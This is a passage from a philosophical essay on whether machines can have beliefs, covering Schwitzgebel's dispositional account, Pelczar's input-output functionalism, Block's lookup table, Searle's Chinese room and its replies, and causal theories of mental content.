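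Another reply is that belief comes in degrees, and that the thermostat has very little of it. Searle agreed that understanding comes in degrees. He said that he understood English well, French less well, German less still and Chinese not at all, but that his car and his adding machine understood nothing. Even if belief comes in degrees, the thermostat may have none, so this reply needs a further reason to think it has some.

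Dennett argued that the richer a system is, the more closely its states are tied to particular surroundings. An engineer could connect a thermostat's mechanism to a float and a valve, and it would then control the water level in a tank. Nothing in the mechanism makes its states about the temperature of a room rather than the level of a tank. Now suppose the engineer adds a camera, a memory of past winters, a way to ask people whether they are cold and a way to order fuel. Far fewer surroundings would fit this system, and it would be much harder to interpret its states as being about water in a tank. Dennett saw no particular point at which such a device begins to represent the world, but the difference between the simple thermostat and the richer system is large and does not depend on the observer.

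This gives psychologists a subject again, but it means abandoning McCarthy's slogan. If the simple thermostat's states fit a tank as well as a room, it hardly has the definite belief that the room is too cold. Searle would still not accept the richer machine as a believer. He agreed that we would credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a person, but he regarded that attribution as a hypothesis about what produces the behaviour. He said we should give up the hypothesis if we learned that a formal program accounts for everything the robot does.

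### Belief as a pattern on the surface

Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, argues that belief depends entirely on readily observed facts about the believer. He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone disposed to act and react as extraverts do. Something in the brain explains why a person is like this, but anyone with the same dispositions would be just as extraverted, whatever their brain was like.

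His example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this tends to say so when asked, refuses to wear them, feels revolted at the sight of them and thinks less of a friend's taste if the friend buys a pair. These tendencies hold only when nothing interferes. The same person might wear plaid dungarees to put off an unwanted suitor, and this too fits the belief.

Schwitzgebel's "surface" includes more than a behaviourist would allow. Besides dispositions to behave, it includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise or silent speech, and dispositions to enter other mental states, such as drawing a conclusion. He would define these other mental states together by Lewis's method, so that their definitions ultimately refer only to behaviour and experience. The surface excludes brain states and the details of how a mind stores and processes information.

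He defends the view partly with imagined cases. In one, an alien's internal structure is as different from ours as possible. It sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees, recoils in horror, and from then on acts, feels and reasons like a person who finds them hideous. He suggests that most of us would say the alien believes they are hideous. We would not say this of a being with an internal structure like ours but none of these dispositions.

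Schwitzgebel also argues from our reasons for caring about belief. Suppose Trina believes dungarees are hideous. Jordan has the same dispositions but a different internal structure, so he only "schmelieves" it. We would want a word for what they share, since knowing it helps us decide which birthday presents to avoid, and Schwitzgebel thinks this is what "belief" means or ought to mean.

The main alternative is representationalism, which Schwitzgebel describes in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* as the view that a person believes something when the right kind of representation plays the right causal role in their thinking. He objects that it assumes too much about how minds work inside. A supposed advantage of his own view is that it allows for people who only partly fit the pattern for a belief. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, denies that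 this works and argues that representationalists can do better by recognising that people store beliefs in many different formats.

The alien example shows that a believer need not be built as we are, but not that any internal structure would do. A theory could exclude some structures without requiring ours. Schwitzgebel's practical argument has a similar limit. It explains why we need a word for what Trina and Jordan share, but they might also share some general internal organisation, even though they differ in the details.

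For machines, Schwitzgebel proposes the term "belief*", which leaves out consciousness. A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it:

- consistently says so when someone asks;
- often says so when the fact matters to something else it is writing;
- rarely denies it or professes ignorance of it;
- uses it with its other beliefs* to reach conclusions that matter to its answers;
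- keeps these tendencies unless it receives evidence to the contrary.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then cobalt after listing the elements in order. ChatGPT 4.5 changed its answer about whether waffles are better than eggs. He concluded that the models of the time lacked beliefs* on such matters, although they came close on common knowledge like the capital of France. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so his conditions are now more interesting than his verdict.

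Schwitzgebel expects robots to make talk of belief almost unavoidable. Suppose that a nurse's robot leaves some pills in a drawer and somebody secretly moves them. When the pills are due, the robot goes to the drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anybody has moved them. People will naturally say that the robot believed the pills were there, and Schwitzgebel predicts that in time they will drop the asterisk and "belief" will change its meaning. Until then, he thinks, a robot with no conscious experience is at best an in-between case of belief. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use a different standard, which considers a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act.

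### Equal inputs and outputs

Input-output functionalism is the view that any two systems with the same input-output properties have the same mental properties. Michael Pelczar defends a version of it in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*. A brain's input surface consists of the nerve cells that receive signals directly from the body, and its output surface consists of those that send signals directly to the muscles. Its input-output properties are the states of these surfaces over time and how its output depends on earlier input. If a robot's artificial brain had the same input-output properties as yours, and you believe that voles are mammals, the robot would believe it too, even if its internal wiring were nothing like yours.

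Pelczar argues first from causes. Our beliefs and desires are whatever is mainly responsible for the behaviour that people take as evidence of them. He says the input-output features of our brains are mainly responsible for that behaviour, so beliefs and desires must be features of this kind. He also argues from evolution. Natural selection favoured brains because they made bodies behave in advantageous ways, and it shaped their internal wiring mainly through the wiring's effects on behaviour. Since thinking is what brains evolved to do, thinking must also be one of their input-output properties.

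Pelczar admits that neither argument rules out the view that belief consists partly in how a brain produces its outputs. The brain's internal wiring explains why its output depends on input as it does, so the wiring is plausibly responsible for behaviour too. Pelczar holds that his opponents must say which internal features belief requires, and why.

Pelczar's theory differs from behaviourism because it concerns the brain and not the body. If surgeons disconnected a sane man's brain and reconnected it to his body so that he behaved as if he were insane, his brain would not have changed, so Pelczar concludes that his beliefs would not have changed either. Likewise, a completely paralysed person whose brain matches yours has your beliefs, despite being unable to act on them.

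Pelczar has to give up any general rule about which input-output properties are beliefs. Instead, we must begin with our own case and look for resemblances. If explorers found a spacecraft full of living alien brains in vats, with surfaces unlike ours, they could not use the theory to work out what the brains believed.

### Block's lookup table

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), devised a machine to show that the right behaviour is not enough for intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all. He started from Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. If the test lasts an hour, only finitely many conversations are possible. Block imagined programmers writing down every conversation in which one party replies sensibly. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the conversations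 that begin with A, picks one and prints its next sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence, and it continues this way until the test ends.

Equivalently, the programmers could store a tree, with a branch for each thing the judge might say and one reply on each branch. Even a short conversation needs an enormous tree. Suppose that the judge can choose among only 1,000 inputs at each turn and takes ten turns. The tree then has 1,000 branches after one turn, a million after two, and after ten:

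1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰

Programmers who wrote a billion replies a second would need about 32 trillion years to finish, more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Real conversations are far more varied. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allowed the judge at most 85 words a turn, nearly all of them common, and estimated more than 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs for a single turn. Over fifty turns, the number of possibilities would have more than 17,000 digits.

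Block held that such a machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster", however well it talked. He compared it to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's brilliant moves come from the grandmasters, just as the machine's witty replies come from its programmers. Block added that programmers could in principle extend the method to a robot's senses and movements, because a creature's sense organs might pass on only finitely many different signals in a given time. The robot would then behave like a person in every situation.

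If Block is right, his machine is a problem for the accounts that look only at behaviour. Dennett's strategy would predict the machine's behaviour as well as it predicts Aunt Bertha's, and the machine would meet all of Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief*. Even McCarthy's criteria don't clearly exclude it, since we could assign a set of beliefs to each position in the tree. McCarthy himself raised the possibility of a lookup machine in 1956, when, according to McDermott, he and Claude Shannon held that a definition of thinking must involve how a machine arrives at its answers.

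Block rests his verdict on the claim that the programmers did all the thinking. That claim is open to question because, as McDermott points out, the table need not come from people imagining conversations. If a computer model of a mind is possible, an automatic procedure could turn it into a table by working out every reply in advance. Anyone who credited the original program with mental states could not then deny them to the table without further argument. McDermott's point weakens the comparison with Jones, but it does not show that the table keeps the program's mental states as well as its answers.

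The way the table stores information is a stronger reason for doubt. In one of McDermott's examples, the judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. An ordinary program could store the name once and reuse it. The table has separate sets of branches for Pradeep, Michio and every other name. In the ten-turn version, each set contains 10²⁷ branches, and two sets may differ only in the name. Each reply that uses the name contains its own copy, so if the programmers mistyped "Pradeep" in one, the others would still be correct.

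Pelczar objects that the machine's later replies do depend on its earlier states. He describes it as a workbook of spreadsheets, in which each input determines both an output and the sheet to open next. The open sheet therefore depends on what the judge has said, including his name. But it reflects the whole conversation so far, much as each state of Putnam's machine table is a state of the entire system. No part of the sheet is a belief about the name that could combine with separate desires and beliefs, as x and y combine in Lewis's definition. Pelczar would count the belief as a pattern in what the machine is disposed to output. He would say that the machine infers one thing from others if it would not have the pattern for the first without the patterns for the others.

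The table shows that two systems could respond identically to every input even though only one of them has the separate, interacting states that Lewis's definition requires. This does not prove that belief requires such states, because Pelczar can accept the difference and call it irrelevant. It is harder for him to explain why 10²⁷ independently written entries should amount to a single belief about a man's name.

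Block needed only a possible case to refute a definition, so his argument does not require that anyone could build the table. Some philosophers say that the table lacks a mind because it is inefficient, but Pelczar reasonably replies that a brain that wasted energy could still think. The impossibility of building the table matters a great deal for judging actual machines, because no machine that fits in the universe can store a separate reply for every conversation. A machine that answers sensibly across a vast range of new questions must therefore reuse stored information, so its behaviour is good evidence of some shared inner structure, though it does not show which structure the machine has.

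## The Chinese room argument against belief by program alone

Block's lookup table answers sensibly, but its method is so crude that a functionalist can ask for a better one. Searle devised the Chinese room to show that no method would be good enough if it consisted only of running a program. He tested any theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if one's own mind worked as the theory describes. He applied this test to the claim that Schank's computer understood the stories it answered questions about.

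### The man in the room

A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room. He is not sure he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese, or from meaningless squiggles. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch with those in another. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes, and he follows the rules to work out which ones to hand back.

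The man doesn't know what the people outside call all this. They call the first batch a script, Schank's term for general information about things such as what happens in restaurants. They call the second batch a story and the third a set of questions about it. The symbols he hands back are "answers", and the English rules are "the program".

Suppose the story is about a customer who is served a burnt hamburger, and the question is whether he ate it. The man compares shapes, copies out symbols and passes them through the door. A Chinese reader sees the correct answer, that the customer did not eat it. Searle supposes that the programmers eventually write such good rules, and the man follows them so well, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. Yet the man doesn't know that the symbols tell a story, let alone one about a restaurant, so he can hardly believe that the customer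 left without eating.

The people outside also give the man stories and questions in English, his native language, and he answers those just as well. His failure to understand the Chinese stories can't be due to stupidity, because he understands the English ones. He knows what the English words mean, but for the Chinese he has only the rules. Turing's test cannot detect this difference, since both sets of answers would pass.

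Supporters of strong AI thought that such programs also explain human understanding, so they would have to say that the man reads English by doing more of what he does with the Chinese symbols. Searle found this incredible but admitted that he had not shown it to be false.

The argument is about belief as well as language. Searle explained in a note that understanding involves having mental states that are true or otherwise successful, but that his argument concerned only whether someone has the states. If running the program were enough to make someone believe that the customer did not eat the hamburger, the man in the room would believe it.

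### The premises

The abstract of the 1980 article contains five propositions:

1. Certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality.
2. Running a computer program is never by itself sufficient for intentionality.
3. Therefore the brain does not produce intentionality by running a program (from 1 and 2).
4. Anything that produces intentionality must have causal powers equal to those of the brain (from 1).
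5. Therefore nobody could create intentionality artificially just by designing programs, without duplicating those causal powers (from 2 and 4).

Searle took it as an empirical fact that causal features of the brain produce intentionality, and he used the Chinese room to argue that running a program is never sufficient for it. The room doesn't support his claim about causal powers, so someone could accept everything he said about the man in the room and still reject that claim.

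The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument from the room itself in three lines:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for conversing in Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. I could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

From 1984 onwards, Searle also gave a more abstract version, which relies on the difference between syntax and semantics. Syntax concerns the shapes of symbols and the rules for arranging them, while semantics concerns what they mean. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* reports the form he used in 1990, when he called the premises axioms. Slightly reworded, they are:

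- A1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
- A2. Minds have mental contents, or semantics.
- A3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor is sufficient for it.
- C1. Therefore programs neither constitute minds nor are sufficient for them.

An example from logic shows why someone would accept A3. A student can learn to write down B whenever she has written A and "if A then B", without knowing what A and B stand for. The rule works equally well whether they are about the weather or chess, so nothing in it determines what they are about.

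This version looks more rigorous than the story about the room, but it depends on that story. About a decade later, Searle wrote that the conclusion "follows immediately" from the formal nature of programs and the content of minds. But it also requires A3, which Searle supported with the room, so any doubt about what the room establishes also applies to the axioms. In addition, A1 holds only for programs in the abstract, since a computer running one has electrical and mechanical properties as well as syntax.

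### What follows and what does not

The scope of the conclusion is easier to see in symbols. Let R(s, C) mean that system s runs program C, and U(s) that s understands Chinese. Strong AI about Chinese is then the claim that some program gives understanding to everything that runs it:

∃C ∀s (R(s, C) → U(s))

Searle's claim is that for every program, something could run it without understanding:

∀C ∃s (R(s, C) ∧ ¬U(s))

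Each formula is the negation of the other, provided "every system" includes merely possible systems, such as the man in the room. Searle's claim covers every program, so he could not establish it from Schank's program alone. He therefore let the man have "any formal program you like".

A much stronger claim would be that nothing that runs such a program understands Chinese:

∀C ∀s (R(s, C) → ¬U(s))

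The Chinese room argument is meant to show that running a program is not sufficient for understanding, which leaves open that something running a program can think. Searle held that everything is a digital computer under some description, and that people run any number of programs and can think. Similarly, penguins show that having wings is not sufficient for flight, though sparrows can fly. A computer might understand Chinese while running a program, as long as something besides the program helped to make it so.

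In 1980 Searle also concluded that Schank's computer understands nothing, because it has nothing more than he has when he works with the Chinese symbols. The computer's program gives it nothing that Searle lacks, but the computer also has circuits, and the thought experiment doesn't show what circuits can do. When the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn objected, Searle replied that he had no proof in advance that a system of chips could not have intentionality, and that this was an empirical question. So the room by itself cannot show that any particular computer lacks beliefs.

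Nor does it show that programs contribute nothing to human understanding. Searle said only that nobody had given a reason to think they do.

### The systems reply

Searle presented the example to researchers in artificial intelligence before he published it. One common response, which he associated with Berkeley, is that the man is only part of a larger system, which also includes the ledger of rules, scratch paper for calculations and banks of Chinese symbols. According to this response, the man doesn't understand the story, but the whole system does.

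Searle answered by imagining that the man memorises the rules and symbols, does the calculations in his head and works outdoors. The man now contains the whole system, yet he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that the system does not understand it either, "because there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him".

In its plain form, this inference is invalid. Even if the man does not understand Chinese and the system is part of him, it does not follow that the system does not understand Chinese, because a part can have properties that the whole lacks. A man who weighs 80 kilograms, for example, has a heart that weighs much less. The same may be true of mental abilities. The philosopher Jack Copeland, whose discussion the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, suggests that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball. Many good fielders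 could not solve those equations if asked.

Another of Searle's objections to the systems reply compared two parts of the man. The part that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only that one squiggle follows another. Searle also thought the reply assumed what it should prove, since the only reason to credit the Chinese part with understanding is that its answers would pass Turing's test. But his description of that part has the same fault. The story stipulates only that the symbols are squiggles to the man, and the two sides disagree about whether they are squiggles to the system.

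Searle also objected that if input, output and a program between them were enough for understanding, too many things would understand. His stomach takes something in, changes it and passes it on, so at some level of description it processes information and runs programs. By that standard it understands something, and so do his heart and liver. The stomach receives food rather than information, but this does not distinguish it from the room, because the Chinese symbols contain no information for the man inside either, and people outside could treat food as information.

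Searle objects that the systems reply would also attribute understanding to a stomach. This is a good objection to the view that every program produces understanding, but few people hold that view. The room's answers are relevant and true when translated with an ordinary Chinese dictionary compiled long before the conversation began. To read a stomach's output as answers about restaurants, an interpreter would have to invent a new code after each meal. Defenders of the systems reply can therefore treat the two cases differently, though this difference alone does not prove that the room understands anything.

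Searle said he was embarrassed to answer the idea that a person who does not understand Chinese might understand it in conjunction with bits of paper. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett complained that Searle kept missing the point. Nobody claims that the larger system gives the man any new power, Dennett wrote, only that the system has the power itself. Dennett had earlier said that he understands English but his brain does not, and Searle had compared this to saying "I digest pizza" while denying that one's stomach does. Dennett replied that the comparison depends on the verb, since it sounds much odder to say that a stomach eats or enjoys pizza. The example at least shows that ordinary language assigns some activities to the whole person and others to a part, so we can't settle who understands Chinese just by finding where the work takes place.

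### A second mind in the same head

If the man has memorised the system, it can no longer be larger than he is. Several of Searle's critics suggested that it might instead be a second mind that depends on the man's activity without his knowing about it. McCarthy called the man Mr Hyde and the process he carries out Dr Jekyll. He wrote that everyone agrees Hyde does not understand Chinese, but that Jekyll might, if he also meets certain other conditions for understanding. In Searle's example, Hyde follows a program that specifies Jekyll, whereas in Stevenson's novel the two take turns using one body.

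Robert Wilensky, a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagined someone passing a note into the room to ask, in Chinese, "Do you understand Chinese?" The reply, also in Chinese, is "Of course." Someone then asks the man the same question in English, and he says no. Wilensky thought each answer might be correct for the system that gave it. A computer's circuits may be unable to sort a list although a program running on them can, and single nerve cells probably understand little or nothing. He thought the room confuses us because the man is much cleverer than his job requires. If a device that could only move symbols replaced him, we would be less tempted to identify it with the whole system.

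Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, of the University of Sussex, accused Searle of assuming that no other mind could depend on the mental processes of the man in the room without his knowledge. They imagined that the rules required the man to use what he saw around him. The second mind, which they called a passenger, might then learn things about him from his behaviour and what other people said, without his noticing. They compared this to some cases of multiple personality.

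Searle denied making any such assumption and said that, for all he knew, another mind could exist in this way. He assumed only that nobody understands Chinese without knowing what any of the words mean, and he applied this to every subsystem inside him. That is reasonable, but it does not establish whether the passenger knows what the words mean, and neither does the man's ignorance if a passenger could exist without his noticing. To show that the passenger does not know, Searle has to rely on the principle that following formal rules never produces meaning, which is what he wanted to prove with the room.

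Later philosophers developed these suggestions into the virtual-mind reply. According to this reply, the running program creates a new mind, much as one games console can create several characters, and this mind understands Chinese, rather than the man or the whole room. David Cole supports the reply by imagining that people outside ask in Chinese how tall the person inside is, where he lives and what he had for breakfast. The answers will not be true of Searle or express his beliefs. The same program might also answer questions in Korean with a different set of memories, and the Chinese and Korean speakers might each deny knowing the other's language. If both were real minds, they would have incompatible properties, so they could not both be identical with the man.

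Cole's argument shows that if there is any understanding of Chinese, it probably belongs to somebody other than the man, but it doesn't show that there is any. A novelist can also write consistent answers for a character who is taller than she is and had a different breakfast, without creating a second person. The mathematician Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that carrying out a procedure could produce an understanding that has no effect on the consciousness of the person doing it.

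Searle has more to prove than his critics, because he claims that a program could never be enough. He has to rule out a second mind, while they need only show that he has not done so. Wilensky said that the systems reply does not establish strong AI. It shows only that if something other than an ordinary person can understand, the man's failure to understand is no reason to deny that the system does.

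### The brain simulator and the water pipes

Schank's program worked with general information about restaurants, and people may not understand stories that way. Some researchers at Berkeley and MIT proposed a program that instead reproduces every nerve cell firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker as she reads a story and answers questions. They asked how she could understand the story if the program does not.

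Searle found it odd that supporters of strong AI would suggest simulating the brain, because they had hoped to understand the mind without studying the brain. He then changed the example so that the man operates a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse (a junction between nerve cells) in a Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols arrive, the man looks up which valves to open and close, and the pipes produce an answer in Chinese. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. To those who think the man and the pipes together understand it, he replied that the man could carry out all the "firings" in his imagination and still not understand Chinese. Searle concluded that the program simulates only the formal pattern of the firings and not the brain's power to cause mental states.

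The water-pipe version is weaker than the original. In the room, the man seems to do the work that supporters of strong AI call understanding, and he can tell us that he does not understand. With the pipes he is more like a caretaker, so nobody would expect him to understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Searle now relies on a different intuition, that waterworks cannot understand anything. Leibniz used a similar intuition in the early eighteenth century when he held that a visitor inside a thinking machine as large as a mill would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. But a visitor to a brain, such as Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's microbe, would find the same.

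The encyclopedia illustrates the problem with a patient called Otto, whose nerve cells fail one at a time. Surgeons replace each with an artificial cell that Searle controls by radio from his room, following a program without knowing what it is for. Each artificial cell affects its neighbours exactly as the old one did, so Otto behaves as before. After one replacement, Searle's ignorance obviously has no bearing on whether Otto understands what he hears, and it is hard to see why it should matter more after a billion. This does not prove that Otto goes on understanding, because his understanding might fade as real cells disappear. If it does, the reason must be what the cells were doing, not what Searle knows.

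In *Scientific American* in 1990, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland argued that Searle had chosen the wrong kind of system. A brain has a vast number of simple units working at once, rather than a single operator working through a list of rules. No one unit understands English, although the whole brain does. Searle replied by imagining a gymnasium full of people who speak only English and share the work, like the population of China in Block's example. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he thought it obvious that they understand no Chinese, individually or together. Nobody disputes this about the individuals, but Searle can no longer support his claim about the group by appealing to what the man inside the room knows, because no one person carries out the whole program.

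### The wrong program, or the wrong way to run it

The philosopher William Lycan objected that the room is not a counterexample to functionalism because the man has the wrong program. Searle replied that Lycan should say which program is right, and the man would then follow that one. He gave much the same answer to everyone who expected better programs to succeed where Schank's had failed.

Lycan's complaint is convincing when applied to Schank's program. Sloman and Croucher pointed out that a message in Chinese saying that the man's house is on fire would not send him running home, even if he handled its symbols correctly. Nothing in him combines with his desire to save the house, so functionalists can agree with Searle that he does not believe it is on fire. Schank's program had neither a house nor any desires for such a belief to combine with. Sloman and Croucher thought that understanding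 required a much larger program, in which beliefs, motives, perceptions and decisions affect one another.

If somebody wrote such a program, Searle could still imagine the man running it. Searle would be right that the man would not acquire the program's beliefs, because its states would be connected to its motives and not to his. But that leaves open whether the system has beliefs that the man lacks. Lycan's objection therefore cannot replace the systems reply, but it makes that reply more plausible, because a system with motives and perceptions is a better candidate for belief than one that only answers questions about restaurants.

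In 2001, the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed the example for a different reason, that a program able to pass for a Chinese speaker was still science fiction. Language models now converse fluently in Chinese, so this objection no longer applies.

William Smythe, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, questioned the way the man runs the program. He distinguished two ways a physical system can run one. A system that can already interpret instructions can follow the program by interpreting it, as the person with the card does in the thermostat example. Or a system's parts can simply work in the way the program describes, as the metal strip does. The man in the room has to understand his English rules, so he runs the program in the first way. Smythe concluded that the thought experiment applies to systems that interpret rules but not to those that have the rules built in. He thought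 a complete account of any computer must include some built-in operations.

Searle replied that the man could have the program built in too. He would then answer Chinese questions automatically in Chinese, but he would understand the language no better. The only change would be that he no longer acted voluntarily.

Smythe had partly anticipated this. He argued that if the operations were really built into the man, the man would no longer be in a position to report that the system lacked mental states. We believe the man in the original room partly because he attends to every step. If Chinese came out of his mouth as automatically as a knee-jerk reflex, he could truthfully say that he did not understand it. But the part of his brain that produced this report would have had no role in producing the Chinese, so his testimony would be weak evidence about the system. Smythe thought the room weakened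 one motive for believing in strong AI without refuting it, though he doubted strong AI for other reasons.

Fodor later argued that a system runs a program only if each symbol directly causes the next step, with no person in between. On this stricter view, the man does not run the program. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate of all the criticisms, since it implies that the man fails to carry out the steps precisely because he sets out to. Searle seems right, because Turing's paper machine runs a program even though a person does the work. Smythe's more modest point is unaffected, because he accepts that the man runs the program and questions only what we can learn from him.

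### Whether the argument rests on intuition

Block said that the force of Searle's argument depends on an intuition that certain things do not think. He added that intuitions can be wrong, and that science sometimes gives us good reason to overrule them. Others reminded Searle that people once found it obvious that the earth was flat. Dennett called the room an "intuition pump", a story that pushes people towards a conclusion without proving it.

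Searle replied that it is a plain fact, not an intuition, that he does not understand Chinese, and that this would remain a fact if somebody gave him rules for rearranging Chinese symbols. He conceded that he could be wrong even about this, but said that refuting him would require showing, at a minimum, that he unconsciously knew what many Chinese expressions mean.

Searle has a good case as far as the man is concerned. The philosopher Larry Hauser suggests that the man might understand Chinese without realising it, and warns against concluding that he doesn't just because it seems that way to him. But outside the task, the man can't translate a word, follow an order in Chinese or recognise a hamburger from its Chinese name, which confirms what he says about himself. Searle has no comparable evidence about the whole system when he says that the man with his papers, or the pipes, or the people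 in the gymnasium understand nothing, and here Block's description seems fair.

Dennett tried to produce the opposite intuition by supposing that the robot the program controls is the man's own body. He suggested that the man would then understand Chinese. Searle objected that Dennett had left out what was going on in the man's mind. If one of the rules is to pass the salt to anybody who holds up a certain sign, the man will soon guess that the sign means "pass the salt". But he will have learned this by connecting the sign with the salt, which is more than rearranging symbols. Searle thought one could equally describe a case in which the man controlled his own body but had no way to learn what anything meant. Since both cases are possible, Dennett's example does not show that the program alone would be enough for understanding.

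The Churchlands compared Searle's argument to that of a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The man is producing such waves, but much too slowly for anyone to see them. Steven Pinker thinks that Searle has slowed thinking down in the same way. A human brain has very roughly a hundred trillion synapses, so a man who adjusted one valve a second, with one valve for each synapse, would need more than three million years to adjust them all once. Our intuitions about a system on that scale are no more reliable than our intuitions about the population of China.

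Speed may explain our reaction without being essential to understanding. Dennett thinks that a creature too slow to cope with its surroundings is not intelligent in any practical sense. Tim Maudlin disagrees, and if we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would hardly conclude that we had never understood our own languages. The comparison with light is also incomplete, because physicists can explain why low-frequency waves are invisible, but nobody can explain equally well how fast symbol processing could become understanding. The Churchlands' example therefore shows only that Searle's intuition could be mistaken.

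Wilensky suspected that the intuition was not about intentionality. It bothered him little to hear that a computer understands something, rather more to hear that it believes something, and much more to hear that it loves or feels pain. These states become more subjective, but not more directed at anything. He added that if the man in the room followed a program simulating a vague anxiety about nothing in particular, we would be equally reluctant to say that anybody felt it, although such anxiety has no intentionality. Searle agreed that he could have used pains or tickles, and said he had chosen understanding because supporters of strong AI considered it their best case. His answer is consistent but does not rebut Wilensky's suspicion. If we are reacting to the absence of feeling, our reaction counts against machines having beliefs only if belief requires some kind of conscious experience.

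## Whether causal links to the world give symbols their meaning

The man in the Chinese room copies out a symbol for hamburgers, but no hamburger ever affects what he does. Many philosophers think this missing connection explains why the symbols mean nothing. They hold that an inner state is about whatever causes it in the right way. On this view, a machine could have states about hamburgers if hamburgers affected it in the right way. Searle replied that outside causes add no meaning to a symbol.

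The words "in the right way" are necessary because people make mistakes. Suppose Nora sees a cow across a field while walking home at dusk and takes it for a horse. Let HORSE be the inner state she is in whenever she takes something for a horse. Horses usually cause this state, but this time a cow has caused it. If a state were about everything that causes it, HORSE would mean "horse or badly lit cow", and Nora would be right about the animal in the field. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. A causal theory of belief must solve it, because beliefs can be false.

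### Three causal theories of content

Fred Dretske, an American philosopher, started from the way natural signs carry information, as smoke carries information about fire. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that his condition is strict. A state carries the information that something is so only if the state makes it certain, given suitable background conditions. For HORSE to carry the information that a horse is present, the following must hold, where k stands for the background conditions:

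P(a horse is present | HORSE, k) = 1

Suppose that HORSE occurs in Nora on 100 evenings, and that the animal is a horse on 95 of them and a cow on the other five. The probability of a horse is only 0.95, so HORSE does not carry the information that a horse is present. The disjunction problem therefore returns, because HORSE does carry the information that a horse or a badly lit cow is present, which has a probability of 1.

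Dretske answered that a state's content is the information it carries when the person finishes learning to use it. If Nora learned to recognise horses in daylight, HORSE came to mean "horse", and she is wrong about the cow because it set off the state after her lessons had ended. Fodor objected that a cow at dusk would have set off the state during the lessons too, if one had come by. Dretske could reply that good light was among the background conditions, but he would then need a way to choose these conditions other than listing the ones in which Nora would be right. Some philosophers require only that the state raise the probability that a horse is present. This is too weak, because HORSE also raises the probability that a badly lit cow is present.

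Fodor's own solution, which he published in 1987, compares the two causal connections. Let H be the claim that horses cause HORSE, and C the claim that cows in poor light cause it. HORSE means "horse" if both claims are true and C depends on H, but H does not depend on C:

- if horses did not cause HORSE, cows in poor light would not cause it either (¬H □→ ¬C);
- if cows in poor light did not cause HORSE, horses still would (¬C □→ H).

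The box and arrow mean "if the first were so, the second would be so". Nora mistakes the cow for a horse only because, in that light, it resembles the animals that normally set off the state. If she bought better glasses, cows would no longer cause HORSE, but horses still would. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. It makes applying HORSE to the cow an error, whether or not the cow appeared during her lessons. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate asymmetric dependence with a mule painted to look like a zebra.

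Critics pointed out that horses cause HORSE only through how they look. If horse-like appearances did not trigger the state, horses would not either, but the appearances might still trigger it even if real horses never did. By Fodor's test, HORSE would then be about an appearance, and Nora would be right about the cow after all. Fodor replied that no particular appearance is essential, since a whinny, a hoofprint or a farmer's remark can also make Nora think of a horse. This is a fair reply for people, who can recognise a thing in many ways, but it is weaker for simple creatures and devices that can detect something in only one way.

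Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, explained error through function. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to do so, because pumping is what earlier hearts did that helped animals to survive. She applied the same idea to inner states. Roughly, HORSE is about horses if:

1. states of this kind have, in the past, helped the systems that use them to do their work;
2. they helped because a horse was present when they occurred.

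Learning can also give a state a function, so HORSE can have one even though Nora was not born with it. Perhaps she kept the state as a child because it led her to animals she could ride, and the riding went well only when the animal was a horse. When a cow triggers the state at dusk, the condition that made it useful, the presence of a horse, is missing. Nora is wrong in much the way that a failing heart is defective, although nothing in her has to be broken.

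Philosophers who explain content by function sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. Toads have a state that occurs in response to small, dark, moving objects, and natural selection favoured it because it helped them catch flies. Karen Neander thinks the state represents small, dark, moving objects, so a toad that snaps at a moving pellet is not mistaken. On a view closer to Millikan's, the state represents food, so the toad is mistaken.

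A theory based on history also implies that an exact physical copy of a person could have no beliefs. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and assembling such a copy of a man by chance. The copy would talk and act as the man did, and by Lewis's definition it would have many beliefs. On Millikan's theory it has none, because its states have no history of doing anything useful. She accepts this result, though many functionalists count it against her theory. A copied computer program differs from the swamp copy because somebody made it by copying a system with a history.

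These theories explain what a state is about, but not whether it is a belief, a wish or merely a sign. That depends on its relations to other states. The metal strip in McCarthy's thermostat carries information about the room's temperature, and its maker chose it for that purpose, but this doesn't settle whether the strip's state is a belief. A functionalist can therefore combine these theories with Lewis's method, as the long-arm theorists do when they require that a system's inputs and outputs include things outside it, such as the rain.

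### The robot reply
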